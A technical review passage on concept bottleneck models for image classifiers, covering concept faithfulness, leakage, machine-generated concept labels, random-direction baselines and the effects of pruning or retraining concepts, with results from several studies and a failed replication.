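Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, limit the number of concepts used for each image. They factorize the network's embeddings into concept vectors, compare each new embedding with all of them, and pass only the highest-scoring concepts to a linear classifier. On ImageNet, an average of 42 concepts affect each decision, compared with 4,238 for Label-free CBM, an earlier model whose concepts come from a language model. The older models can use few concepts for each class and still use almost the whole concept bank for each image, because different classes use different concepts.

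Schrodi and colleagues report accuracy close to that of the original networks, but their concepts have no names. A user must infer each concept's meaning from the image patches that match it best. In one check, removing a saw blade from a photograph cut the matching concept's score from about 0.5 to 0.25, so that concept at least responded to the right object.

The MIT method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* also extracts patterns with a sparse autoencoder, but it keeps an even shorter list and has GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, name each pattern. It treats each name as a hypothesis and has the language model label up to 1,000 images per concept for the presence of the named feature. A new concept layer learns from those labels, so the final scores reflect the named feature rather than the autoencoder's original pattern. At about 16 cents per concept,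 the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet cost a little over $400.

To control the length of explanations, the method multiplies each concept's output by its weight and counts how many concepts it takes to reach 95% of the total absolute contribution. The table gives accuracy when that count averages five.

| Dataset | Original network | Five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67% | 73.70% |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.37% | 72.75% |
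| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% |

The model uses an average of five concepts for each prediction, and other concepts can supply the remaining 5%, so Engineers Ireland slightly overstated the limit when it reported that the model uses only five. Lead author Antonio De Santis told the outlet that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours". The model beat the other concept bottlenecks in the comparison at the same explanation length, so a loss of three to seven points is a good result for explanations this short.

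Comparing these figures with PCBM-ReD's suggests that when the concept bank improves, the information in PCBM-h's residual either moves into hundreds of additional concepts or is partly lost if the list has to be short. The backbones differ, so we can't use the two sets of accuracies to calculate exactly how much accuracy each concept adds.

The same network can also yield different concept banks. Rocchi and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders are unstable, since a different starting point, number of patterns or level of sparsity can produce a very different set of concepts that rebuilds the embeddings equally well. They propose checking whether a few of the discovered patterns can be added together to recover concept directions learned from human labels. Passing would make a bank more credible, but the human concepts cover only part of what the network represents, so the check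 can't be used to choose between two banks that differ outside that part.

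## Whether a concept score measures the concept it names

A concept bank can contain all the information a classifier needs even if its vectors are misnamed. Suppose the zebra PCBM's "mane" vector is learned from photographs in which every mane has dry grass behind it. The SVM can't separate the two, so it returns the vector (0, 1, 1), which responds equally to z₂, the mane entry, and z₃, the grass entry. The mane score becomes (z₂ + z₃)/2. With the old weights of 1 on stripes and 4 on mane, the zebra score is z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃.

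Empty grassland with the embedding (0, 0, 2) now has a mane score of 1, which adds 4 points towards "zebra" in the explanation. If this PCBM makes the predictions itself, the explanation has exactly the right weights and decision boundary, because there is no residual path around the concepts and no original head whose predictions could differ. The only mistake is the name "mane", but readers have only that name to tell them what the score measures.

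### Concept faithfulness, fidelity and leakage

Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept vectors faithful if they predict the true concepts as well as possible on the task's own images. Write π(h) for the concept scores of embedding h and c for the true concept values. Faithful vectors minimise

average of L(π(h), c) over images from the task,

where L measures the mismatch between scores and truth. With a standard loss, the ideal score for a yes-or-no concept is the probability that the image shows it.

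The definition requires only the best available vectors, which may still be poor. If a backbone discards most information about leg colour, the best linear score for "grey leg" could be little better than a guess and still count as faithful. Anyone using the definition should also check how accurate the scores are.

Fidelity depends only on how closely the explanation's outputs match the network's, regardless of what the picture shows. If the original head also computed z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the PCBM would have perfect fidelity to it even with the bad "mane" vector.

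Leakage is information about the class that scores carry beyond the concepts themselves. For example, a "head" score might usually be 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs, although both have heads. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage by first ranking the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, and record how far the second outperforms the first. They repeat this with more and more concepts, average the gaps, counting negative ones as zero, and rescale the result so that its maximum is 1. They warn that a model that predicts classes badly will tend to show little leakage, whatever the quality of its concepts.

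Concept scores can be faithful and still leak. In one of Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments, a PCBM with concept vectors learned from the task's own images made no concept errors, but its classifier had a leakage of 0.56 on the NICC measure, where lower is better. When the vectors were learned from very different images, leakage was lower, at 0.41, but the concepts were much less faithful, so choosing the model with less leakage would have meant choosing the one with worse concepts.

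### Why random directions classify well

A classifier can do well even with directions that mean nothing, so good accuracy doesn't show that a concept bank's names are roughly right.

In the original zebra photographs, z₂ always equals z₃, so every embedding has the form (z₁, t, t). Take two vectors with arbitrary entries, (1, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 0). Their inner products with the embedding are a = z₁ + t and b = 2z₁ − t. Solving for the embedding gives z₁ = (a + b)/3 and t = (2a − b)/3, so the zebra score z₁ + 2t equals

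(5a − b)/3.

For the zebra at (1, 2, 2), a is 3, b is 0, and the score is still 5. Someone could label the first vector "stripes" and the second "mane", and the model would be just as accurate as one with real concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case under three assumptions:

- The embeddings lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, so that h = Uz, where the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of unit length and z is a list of m coordinates.
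- The original head is linear, with class scores Wh.
- The concept scores are s = σ(Ph), where P holds K random vectors, K is at least m, and σ is a function that one can undo.

Undoing σ gives PUz. The matrix PU has K rows and m columns, and because P is random, those columns are independent with probability 1. Its pseudoinverse, written (PU)⁺, therefore recovers z exactly. The embedding is Uz, and the original class scores are

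W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(s).

A PCBM doesn't use σ, so this is a single matrix multiplied by the concept scores. The PCBM's ordinary linear classifier can represent it, although the sparsity penalty may prevent training from reaching this exact solution.

The most doubtful assumption is that embeddings lie in a flat subspace. Real embeddings are more likely to lie near a curved surface of fairly low dimension. If so, a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, implies that enough random vectors nearly preserve the distances between all embeddings. The number required grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, but only with the logarithm of the number of entries in the embedding. Recovering the embedding may then take a nonlinear classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that some networks may not have such a surface. Even without one, the scores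 lose no information once there are as many random vectors as entries in the embedding.

One test on CIFAR-100 used a frozen CLIP ResNet-50, with random unit vectors in place of concept vectors, and trained only a sparse linear classifier on the resulting scores. As the number of random vectors grew, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and a linear decoder got better at rebuilding the embeddings from the scores. Post-hoc CBMs with concepts from BRODEN, ConceptNet or GPT-3 did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the CUB bird dataset and a synthetic dataset.

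This also explains how the surrogate in Kumar and Ahuja's check could extract the class from random concepts. Tapli and colleagues describe a related "linearity problem", which lets recent concept bottleneck models bypass the bottleneck entirely.

The argument is weaker for a small concept bank. Eight random vectors usually can't reconstruct a high-dimensional embedding, so the skin model's accuracy is somewhat better evidence for its eight concepts. Only a comparison with eight random vectors would show how much better, and that would require training just one extra linear classifier.

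### Concept images that differ from the task's images

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace unfaithful scores to two causes. The first, which produced the bad "mane" vector, is that the builder learns a concept from one collection of images and applies it to another. "Striped" may mean the same thing in both, but striped fabric and a striped bird can fall in different parts of embedding space, so a boundary that works for one may fail for the other. Ramaswamy (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, had already criticized research on concept explanations for concentrating on new methods and ignoring the choice of these images.

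A result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models used on data unlike their training data, limits the damage:

error on task images ≤ error on concept images + d/2 + Ω + λ.

Here d measures the difference between the two collections that the kind of classifier in use can detect. Ω accounts for the limited number of examples. λ is the lowest combined error that a single set of concept vectors can achieve on both collections.

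Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because they assume that the concept means the same thing in both collections. A shared meaning guarantees that the same rule is correct for both, but λ is small only if a single flat boundary in embedding space can also express that rule in both.

They estimate d by training another classifier, called a discriminator, to tell which collection an embedding came from. If it is wrong on a share ε of the images, then

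d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

A discriminator that can only guess has ε = 0.5, so d is 0 and the concept vectors should transfer well. One that is always right gives d = 2, which adds 1 to the bound and makes it uninformative, because the average error on a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 1. To keep the added error below 0.2, the discriminator must be wrong on more than 40% of images. Few pairs of real datasets are likely to be that similar, so the estimate is more useful for comparing concept collections than as a guarantee.

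The estimate works well for comparisons. Across pairs of synthetic image collections, its correlation with the actual increase in concept error was above 0.9. Between BRODEN and the CUB birds, with equivalent concepts matched, such as CUB's "bill" and BRODEN's "beak", the correlation was above 0.85. In the bird test, examples with the concept came from one dataset and examples without it came from the other, so a "beak" vector could partly reflect differences between the datasets. This makes the test harsher than one using a concept bank with both groups from BRODEN. The estimate is especially practical because it requires no concept labels for the task's images.

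### Labels from another model

A builder can avoid the mismatch by learning concepts from the task's own images, but those images then need concept labels. Label-free CBM uses CLIP's similarity between an image and the concept's name as the label. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, and marks the concept as present when the detector finds a match with enough confidence.

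Such labels contain mistakes, and their effect depends on the pattern. Write p for the model's concept score, c̃ for the machine's label and c for the truth. With squared error, training on the machine's labels ends when the average of (p − c̃)·hⱼ is zero for every entry hⱼ of the embedding. To be the best fit to the truth, the same scores would need the average of (p − c)·hⱼ to be zero. Since p − c = (p − c̃) + (c̃ − c), and the first part averages to zero, what remains is

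average of (c̃ − c)·hⱼ.

This disappears if the labels are correct or if their errors are unrelated to the embedding. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the same condition for the other standard losses.

Suppose a labeller labels every picture that contains water "boat". Its errors all fall on pictures of water without boats, so they correlate with any embedding entry that responds to water, and the "boat" vector shifts towards water. More examples labelled the same way would not correct this. CLIP is prone to a similar error on bird photographs because it tends to assign a bird's dominant colour to every part of its body.

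Random mistakes do much less harm, even though they don't strictly satisfy the condition. Flipping a label turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes, so the error depends on the true label and will correlate with entries that track the concept. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the best score for an obvious yes falls from 1 to 0.75, and for an obvious no it rises from 0 to 0.25. The scores move towards the middle, but a cut-off of 0.5 still gives the right answers.

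### The Elements experiment

Testing all this requires images whose concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small backbone on pictures of several objects and then froze it. The task for the post-hoc CBMs was to classify pictures of single objects into 36 classes.

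Each model had a classifier trained on its concept scores. The researchers replaced this classifier with an oracle, the best rule for predicting classes from true concepts, and applied it to the same scores. The oracle relies on a high score for "red" meaning red, so it fails if the score measures something else, while the trained classifier can use whatever information the score contains.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on task images | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, oracle |
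|---|---|---|---|
| Task's own images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Out-of-distribution images, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task's own images, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task's own images, CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task's own images, DINOv3 labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task's own images, Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The out-of-distribution images, such as abstract patterns, shared a concept's name with the task's images but looked quite different. The concept vectors were 98% accurate on them, so a builder who tested the vectors there would have seen no problem. The trained classifier was also perfect, and only the oracle revealed the failure.

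The model with Grounding DINO labels is the most extreme case. Random guessing would have an accuracy of 1 in 36, or 0.028, so the model's scores gave the oracle almost no useful information. Its concept accuracy could still be 0.85 because any one concept is absent from most pictures. If the 36 classes came from three shapes, three textures and four colours, for example, a model that always predicted "absent" would be right about 70% of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting the concepts in these pictures, which they attribute to its training on natural images. It labelled a few concepts perfectly, including "triangle" and "blue", but the oracle needs the shape, colour and texture together to identify a class.

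Concept accuracy can also understate how good the concept vectors are. Vectors learned from one set of images closer to the task were only 70% accurate on the task's images, yet the oracle reached 0.99 with them. Their average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, so their directions were nearly right and the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was probably wrong. Cosine similarity is also unreliable. It was 0.02 for the model with random label noise, although that model's concepts were 98% accurate.

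Schmalwasser and colleagues propose to detect harmful labelling errors by the errors' average correlation with the entries of the embedding. On Elements, the figure was 0.155 for DINOv3's errors, 0.152 for CLIP's and 0.142 for Grounding DINO's. A smaller figure is better, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. But Grounding DINO's labels produced by far the worst oracle accuracy of the three, and DINOv3's produced the best.

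The measure is a poor way to choose among labellers that all make systematic mistakes, because their correlations differ only slightly and correlation ignores the size of the errors. The condition in the derivation depends on the average product of error and entry. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that errors must be both large and correlated to cause harm, but the ranking uses only correlation. Calculating the correlation also requires true concept labels, and a builder who had those for the whole dataset could train on them directly. A small labelled sample would be enough, but it would also allow a more direct test, such as applying an oracle where the rule from concepts to classes is known.

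Elements is an artificial case, with a tiny backbone and deliberately mismatched images, so nobody should expect an oracle to lose 79 points on ordinary photographs. The more general finding is that the trained classifier reached at least 0.99 in every row, whether its concepts were right or nearly useless.

### Machine labels on three more datasets

Debole and colleagues studied the same problem on a wider range of images, using three datasets. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to spot a red pill-shaped object. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, and the task is to predict each person's recorded gender. CUB has its usual 112 concepts. They gave every model the same human-written list of concepts, so that any difference in quality would come from the labels or the method.

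Debole and colleagues first compared machine labels with human ones. On the birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, so nearly all its "yes" labels were right and it found most of the concepts present. On Shapes3d, its precision was 0.18 and its recall 0.64. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.66 on the birds, but both were 0.13 on Shapes3d. They suspect that the generated scenes are too unlike the models' training data, since concepts such as "red" and "cube" are common. This fits with Grounding DINO's failure on Elements and suggests that a labeller's accuracy on one dataset does little to predict its accuracy on another.

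They then trained concept bottleneck models on the labels. The table compares a standard model trained on human labels with Label-free CBM, which uses CLIP, and VLG-CBM, which uses Grounding DINO. The class score is F1, which combines precision and recall, and the concept score is an average AUROC.

| Dataset | Model | Class score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
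| Shapes3d | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3d | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

An average concept AUROC of 0.25 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It would mean that, for most concepts, the model tended to rank examples without the concept above examples with it, which seems unlikely. The concept scores are probably safer for comparing models than as absolute measures of quality.

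The class score is a poor guide to the quality of the concepts. On CelebA, both models with machine labels predicted the class better than the one with human labels, but their concepts were much worse. On CUB, the bird dataset, Label-free CBM had the worst concepts of the three models yet nearly matched the human-labelled model's class score, while VLG-CBM had good concepts and a lower class score. VLG-CBM on CUB was the only model with machine labels whose concepts came close to the human-labelled ones, because Grounding DINO's labels were accurate on that dataset.

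Human labels don't prevent leakage either, as the 0.41 on CelebA shows. Across 75 trained models, those with better class scores tended to leak more (rank correlation 0.64, and 0.97 on CUB alone). Part of this correlation may come from the measure itself, since models with poor class scores have less room to show leakage.

Debole and colleagues did not test a PCBM. The closest model in their study is LaBo, which also applies a linear layer directly to CLIP's image-text similarities. It had concept scores of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.25 on the three datasets, and a leakage of 0.81 on Shapes3d. LaBo constrains its weights differently, so its class scores may not carry over to a PCBM with text concepts, but its concept scores are more relevant because they don't depend on the final layer.

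### Looking for the concept in the picture

Researchers can also check a PCBM's concepts against individual photographs, as *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* does for the CUB model. It rebuilds the model with the same ResNet-18 and 112 concepts. For each test photograph, it ranks the concepts by their contribution to the predicted species (the weight multiplied by the score) and looks up whether the bird has them.

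The top concept was present in 55.4% of correctly classified photographs. Over the whole test set, the top concept was present in 49.3% of photographs, and 41.2% of the top five concepts were present. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". The top five concepts for a brown pelican included "shorter-than-head bill".

These results are bad for the explanation as users see it, but they don't all count against the concept scores. The ranking uses the size of the contribution, so a concept can come first because its score is strongly negative. If the model had correctly scored a white throat as absent from the redstart, and used that score as evidence, the test would have counted it as a failure. When the ranking used only the concept scores, without the weights, the top concept was present in 84.3% of photographs. Some of that may come from concepts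 that nearly every bird has, but it suggests that the scores are more accurate than the list of contributions. An explanation should at least state whether a concept counted because it was present or absent.

A second test compares each concept's weights for the 200 species with human annotations of which species have it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarities varied widely, with "black eye" at −0.63. A negative similarity is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because only differences between the species' weights affect the prediction. Adding the same number to every "black eye" weight could make the similarity positive without changing the model's output. Most birds in the dataset have black eyes, so the concept does little to distinguish them and training could give its weights almost any values.

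The third test checks where in the picture a score comes from. The last convolutional layers of the backbone produce a grid of values for each entry of the embedding, and the entry is the average over the grid. Multiplying each grid by the matching entry of the concept vector and adding the results gives a heatmap whose average is proportional to the concept score. CUB records the centre of 12 body parts, and these parts cover 89 of the 112 concepts. The test counts how often the hottest region of the top concept's heatmap contains the correct body part.

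| Size of the region | Hits | Expected for a random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the image | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 of the image | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 of the image | 59.0% | 50% |

The chance level in the last column assumes that body parts are spread evenly over the picture. Photographers usually put the bird near the middle, so even a heatmap that highlighted the whole bird without distinguishing its parts should beat that level, and the real margin over chance is even smaller. In one photograph of a white-breasted nuthatch, the heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole body, and in another picture the heatmap for "blue crown" was hottest around the leg.

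A misplaced heatmap doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Late layers of a network combine information from a large part of the image, and if nuthatches always have grey legs, recognising the body is a good way to predict the leg colour. But such a score measures whether the bird looks like a species with grey legs, so it would fail on a bird with unusual legs, which is when a user would want to know the leg colour. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about cows: it doesn't help to learn that hooves were important if the picture doesn't show any. It treats the tests as sanity checks and notes that a model trained on labels for each image would surely do better on them, at a much higher cost.

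### Finding directions first and naming them later

Both causes of failure arise because the builder starts with a name and then looks for a direction to match. Discover-then-Name CBM reverses the order. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts the network has already learned, then names each one with the word from a 20,000-word vocabulary whose CLIP text embedding is closest to the concept's direction (Mahajan, 2026, *Discover-then-name*). This ensures that the direction matters to the backbone, but the closest word may still be a bad description.

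Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to reproduce the results. They confirmed the main ideas, though not to the same extent as the original work, and found that many of the active concepts didn't match their names. They had less data than the original work, which could explain some of the shortfall and perhaps some of the mismatched names. According to the notes to their code, about 68% of the links to the autoencoder's training images still worked in February 2025, and they used only one in ten files from Places365, a large collection of scenes.

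Byrman and colleagues' remedy is an extra round of training that pulls each direction towards the text embedding of its name. People in a user study found the resulting concepts more interpretable, by a statistically significant margin, but the model's accuracy fell slightly. With the setting they found best, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its name's embedding was about 0.54, an angle of 57 degrees. A stronger pull can bring the similarity close to 1, but the directions would then be little more than CLIP's text vectors, as in a PCBM with text concepts, and the model would lose the advantage of using directions found in the network.

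## Whether changing a concept changes the decision

If a skin model classifies a lesion as malignant because of blue whitish veils, removing the veils should make "malignant" less likely. Changing a concept and observing the prediction is therefore a practical test of a concept explanation. An edit changes a concept's weight for every input, which suits a model that has learned a false association. When the model is wrong about a single photograph, an intervention can change the concept's value for that input alone.

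### Reading a concept and changing it

Koh and colleagues found that linear probes fitted to an ordinary network predicted concepts less well than their bottleneck models, for both birds and knee x-rays. The probes got 9% of the birds' yes-or-no attributes wrong, and the bottleneck got 3% wrong. Each bird lacks most of the attributes, so a model can get many of them right by predicting "no". The F1 score, which gives no credit for a correct "no", was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck.

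The bottleneck models had an advantage, since they were trained on concept labels and the ordinary network was not. But Koh and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe would not show how to change the network's activations so that the later layers respond as if the joint space were wide and everything else were unchanged. A probe finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a narrow joint space. Moving the activations along that direction might also change how the network represents bone spurs, or it might have no effect on the later layers. Koh and colleagues call concept interpretations "suggestive but fraught" when there is no way to test this.

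A PCBM avoids this difficulty by replacing the later layers. In the zebra example, raising the mane score by one unit always raises the zebra score by 4, because 4 is the weight. This guarantees that the new classifier responds, but not that the response improves the prediction or that the original head would have responded in the same way.

### Pruning and renormalising

Yuksekgonul and colleagues present easy editing as one of the main benefits of a PCBM. They tested it on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. Each model had to tell five kinds of object apart. In one of the five, called the shifted class, every training photograph also contained something that was missing from the test photographs. For instance, tables appeared with dogs in all the training photographs but with cats in the test photographs. A classifier trained this way is likely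 to give "dog" a positive weight for "table".

Pruning sets that weight to zero. The class then tends to get lower scores than its rivals, so a second step, renormalising, multiplies its remaining positive weights by

1 + (sum of the pruned weights) / (sum of the remaining weights).

Suppose "table" has weights of 2 on dog, 3 on wood and 1 on chair. Pruning "dog" leaves weights that add up to 4, so the rescaling factor is 1 + 2/4 = 1.5, and the new weights are 4.5 on wood and 1.5 on chair. They add up to 6, as the old ones did. This requires no new photographs or further training.

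Setting one class's weight to zero does not always remove the concept from the decision, because the boundary between two classes depends on the difference between their weights. If "dog" had a weight of 2 for "table" and 1 for "bed", a dog in the picture would push the prediction towards "table", but towards "bed" once the "table" weight was set to zero. This may be uncommon, because the sparsity penalty sets many weights to zero, but an editor should still check the other classes' weights.

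Editing a PCBM also doesn't change the backbone or the original head. If a hospital pruned a concept from its PCBM but kept using the original head for diagnosis, it would get the same diagnoses as before.

### The original results

The table gives average accuracies over ten MetaShift scenarios. For the last column, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model further on photographs like those in the test to estimate how much improvement was possible.

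| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and renormalised | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

The full edit gave the PCBM nearly half the gain from fine-tuning, though it takes only seconds. Most of the edit's gain came from renormalising. Pruning alone raised the PCBM's accuracy in five scenarios, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three.

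These accuracies appear to cover only the shifted class. Nearly all the results for single scenarios are multiples of 0.02, as expected from 50 test photographs of one class, whereas 50 photographs from each of five classes would give finer steps. A model that always answered "table" would then get a perfect score when that was the shifted class. Since renormalising raises the remaining weights for the shifted class, part of the gain may come from predicting that class more often, whatever the photograph shows. Enlarging the weights without pruning anything would help test this.

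In these experiments the editor already knew which companion was misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore ran a study with 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, and nine scenarios. The participants saw the ten text concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class and removed any they thought likely to cause errors on new photographs. They did not see the accuracies until afterward. On average, they spent 34 seconds on each scenario and removed 3.65 concepts.

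| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Participants | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| PCBM-h | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |

Random and greedy pruning removed as many concepts as the participants did. At each step, the greedy method used the test photographs to find the removal that helped most. Random pruning lowered accuracy slightly, so the improvement came from the participants' choices. All 30 participants raised the average accuracy, but the gains varied widely across scenarios. The PCBM's accuracy rose from 0.520 to 0.787 for keyboards that had appeared with cats, but only from 0.420 to 0.459 for televisions that had appeared with fireplaces.

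The accuracies in this table also count only the shifted class, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues report overall figures here too. In the keyboard scenario, the participants' edits raised PCBM-h's accuracy on keyboards by 26.8 percentage points and its accuracy over all five classes by 4.7 points, from 0.764 to 0.811. If the other classes had been unaffected, the overall gain would have been 26.8/5, or about 5.4 points. The other classes therefore lost a little accuracy, but this offset only a small part of the gain on keyboards.

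### The failed replication

Midavaine and colleagues reproduced most of the accuracy results but not these. On MetaShift, their PCBM's accuracy was 0.8637 before editing, 0.8639 after pruning and 0.8638 after pruning and renormalising. In their user study, accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.733 when participants chose which concepts to prune, to 0.741 with random pruning and to 0.747 with greedy pruning.

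The replication's starting accuracies are about 20 points higher than the original study's, most likely because they cover all five classes. In the original study, PCBM-h recognised 48% of the televisions in the fireplace scenario but classified 81.6% of all test photographs correctly, close to the replication's 82.2%.

The experiments differed in other ways too. The replication used six MetaShift scenarios and CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, according to the notes to its code, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by dgcnz. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used ten scenarios and a backbone trained on ImageNet, which is a ResNet-50 in their main text but a ResNet-18 in their appendix. CLIP may represent tables well enough that the classifier relies little on dogs, in which case pruning "dog" would change very little. Midavaine and colleagues reported missing details and code, so they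 may not have been able to match the original set-up.

A different measure of accuracy can explain why the gains were smaller, but not why they disappeared. A rise of 9.4 points in one class out of five should still raise overall accuracy by about 1.9 points, but the replication found a gain of at most 0.02 points.

The user study is harder to reconcile, because both teams used CLIP concepts and the original edits also improved the overall measure. If the 0.822 figure does cover five equally large classes and the other classes lost nothing, the 8.9-point fall means the edited class lost about 45 points. Random pruning did almost as badly, and greedy pruning, which had access to the test results, still lost 7.5 points, so poor judgement by the participants can't be the main cause. The ten largest weights in those models probably contributed to correct predictions, and removing several of them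 without renormalising left the class's scores too low compared with those of the other classes.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the replication in the notes to their code, calling it "a very detailed study". Together, the two sets of results show that an edit can help, but that nobody can yet predict when it will. Anyone who edits a PCBM should check the result on photographs without the suspected shortcut, although part of the method's appeal was that it needed no such data.

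### Editing a hybrid

PCBM-h gained less than the PCBM from the MetaShift edits. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that its residual path may still hold information about the pruned concept. In the zebra hybrid, the residual path causes a worse problem. Its total score was

(z₁ + 2z₂) + (−2z₂ + 2z₃) = z₁ + 2z₃,

so mane had no effect on the total despite its displayed weight of 4. A user who sees that weight may reasonably decide that the model relies too much on manes and prune it. The concept part shrinks to z₁, the residual stays the same, and the total becomes

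z₁ − 2z₂ + 2z₃.

The decision did not depend on manes before the edit, and now it does. A bigger mane counts against "zebra".

A zebra in a zoo, with stripes and a mane but no grass, is at (1, 2, 0). Before the edit its score is 1, and the model classifies it correctly. After the edit its score is 1 − 4 = −3, and the model misclassifies it. Renormalising raises the weight on stripes from 1 to 5, which brings the score to 5 − 4 = 1 and corrects the classification. But the term −2z₂ remains, so a zebra with fainter stripes or a larger mane would be misclassified.

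This can happen because the residual was fitted to correct a particular set of concept weights, and it still corrects for those weights after they change. Refitting the residual after every edit would restore accuracy on the training data, but it could also bring back the association the user wanted to remove. The user study suggests that complete cancellation is uncommon in practice, since PCBM-h gained 9.4 points and the PCBM gained 9.9.

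### Removing a concept and refitting the rest

A plain PCBM has no residual path, but its other weights were also fitted with the pruned concept present. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with a simulated example. Concept A's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true class score is zero when A is below 0.5 and 10(A − 0.5) above that. Concept B has no effect on the class, and its score is determined by A. It is 1 − 2A when A is below 0.5 and zero otherwise.

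A linear classifier that uses only A explains about 80% of the variation in the class score, because a straight line can't follow the bend at 0.5. Adding B raises this to 94%. Apart from some random noise, the class score equals

10(A − 0.5) + 5B,

so B supplies the bend. An expert who knows that B is irrelevant would prune it, leaving 10(A − 0.5). At A = 0 this gives −5 instead of 0. Averaged over all values of A, and ignoring the noise, its squared error is 1.6 times that of always guessing the mean. Fitting a new line to A would bring the explained share back to 80%. The expert was right about the concept, and the edit still ruined the model until somebody refitted the other weight.

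In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested removal and refitting on real images. One dataset was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Six people reviewed a post-hoc CBM's concepts and marked those that seemed spurious, such as "beach" or "forest". Enouen and Galhotra deleted these concepts for every class, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues had pruned concepts for one class. The table shows average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, in percent.

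| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5 | 25.8 | 92.9 | 84.5 |
| Concepts removed | 61.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 | 73.9 |
| Removed, then retrained | 66.9 | 33.2 | 93.1 | 84.4 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 73.6 | 51.9 | 93.4 | 89.3 |

Removal alone reduced performance on the worst group in both datasets. Results varied between sessions, with standard deviations of about 15 points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. PIP-Net, a different kind of concept model, gained two to three points from removal. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference, since PIP-Net had 100 to 200 and the post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30. With so few concepts, a classifier that has relied on the background may have little left to use after removal.

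Ordinary retraining raised accuracy again on Waterbirds, partly because the model relied on other concepts linked to the background. After users had removed the obvious scenery concepts, "water" appeared among the top concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among those for landbirds. Any concept that indicated the background still helped predict the label in the training photographs.

CBDebug, the method Enouen and Galhotra propose, changes the training data as well. It scores every training image on the concepts that users marked. Then it trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairings of these scores with bird classes from randomly shuffled ones. If η is the estimated probability that a pairing came from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight

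η / (1 − η).

A waterbird on grass is rare in the real data and might have η = 0.8, which gives it a weight of 4, while one on a lake might have η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. The method also blends pictures of the marked concepts, such as bamboo, into some of the low-weight images. Finally, it retrains the linear layer with the backbone still frozen. The worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds doubled to about 52%, which is still close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

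The concept list let people describe what was wrong here. Repairing the model required the training images and a new classifier, which is much more work than setting a weight to zero.

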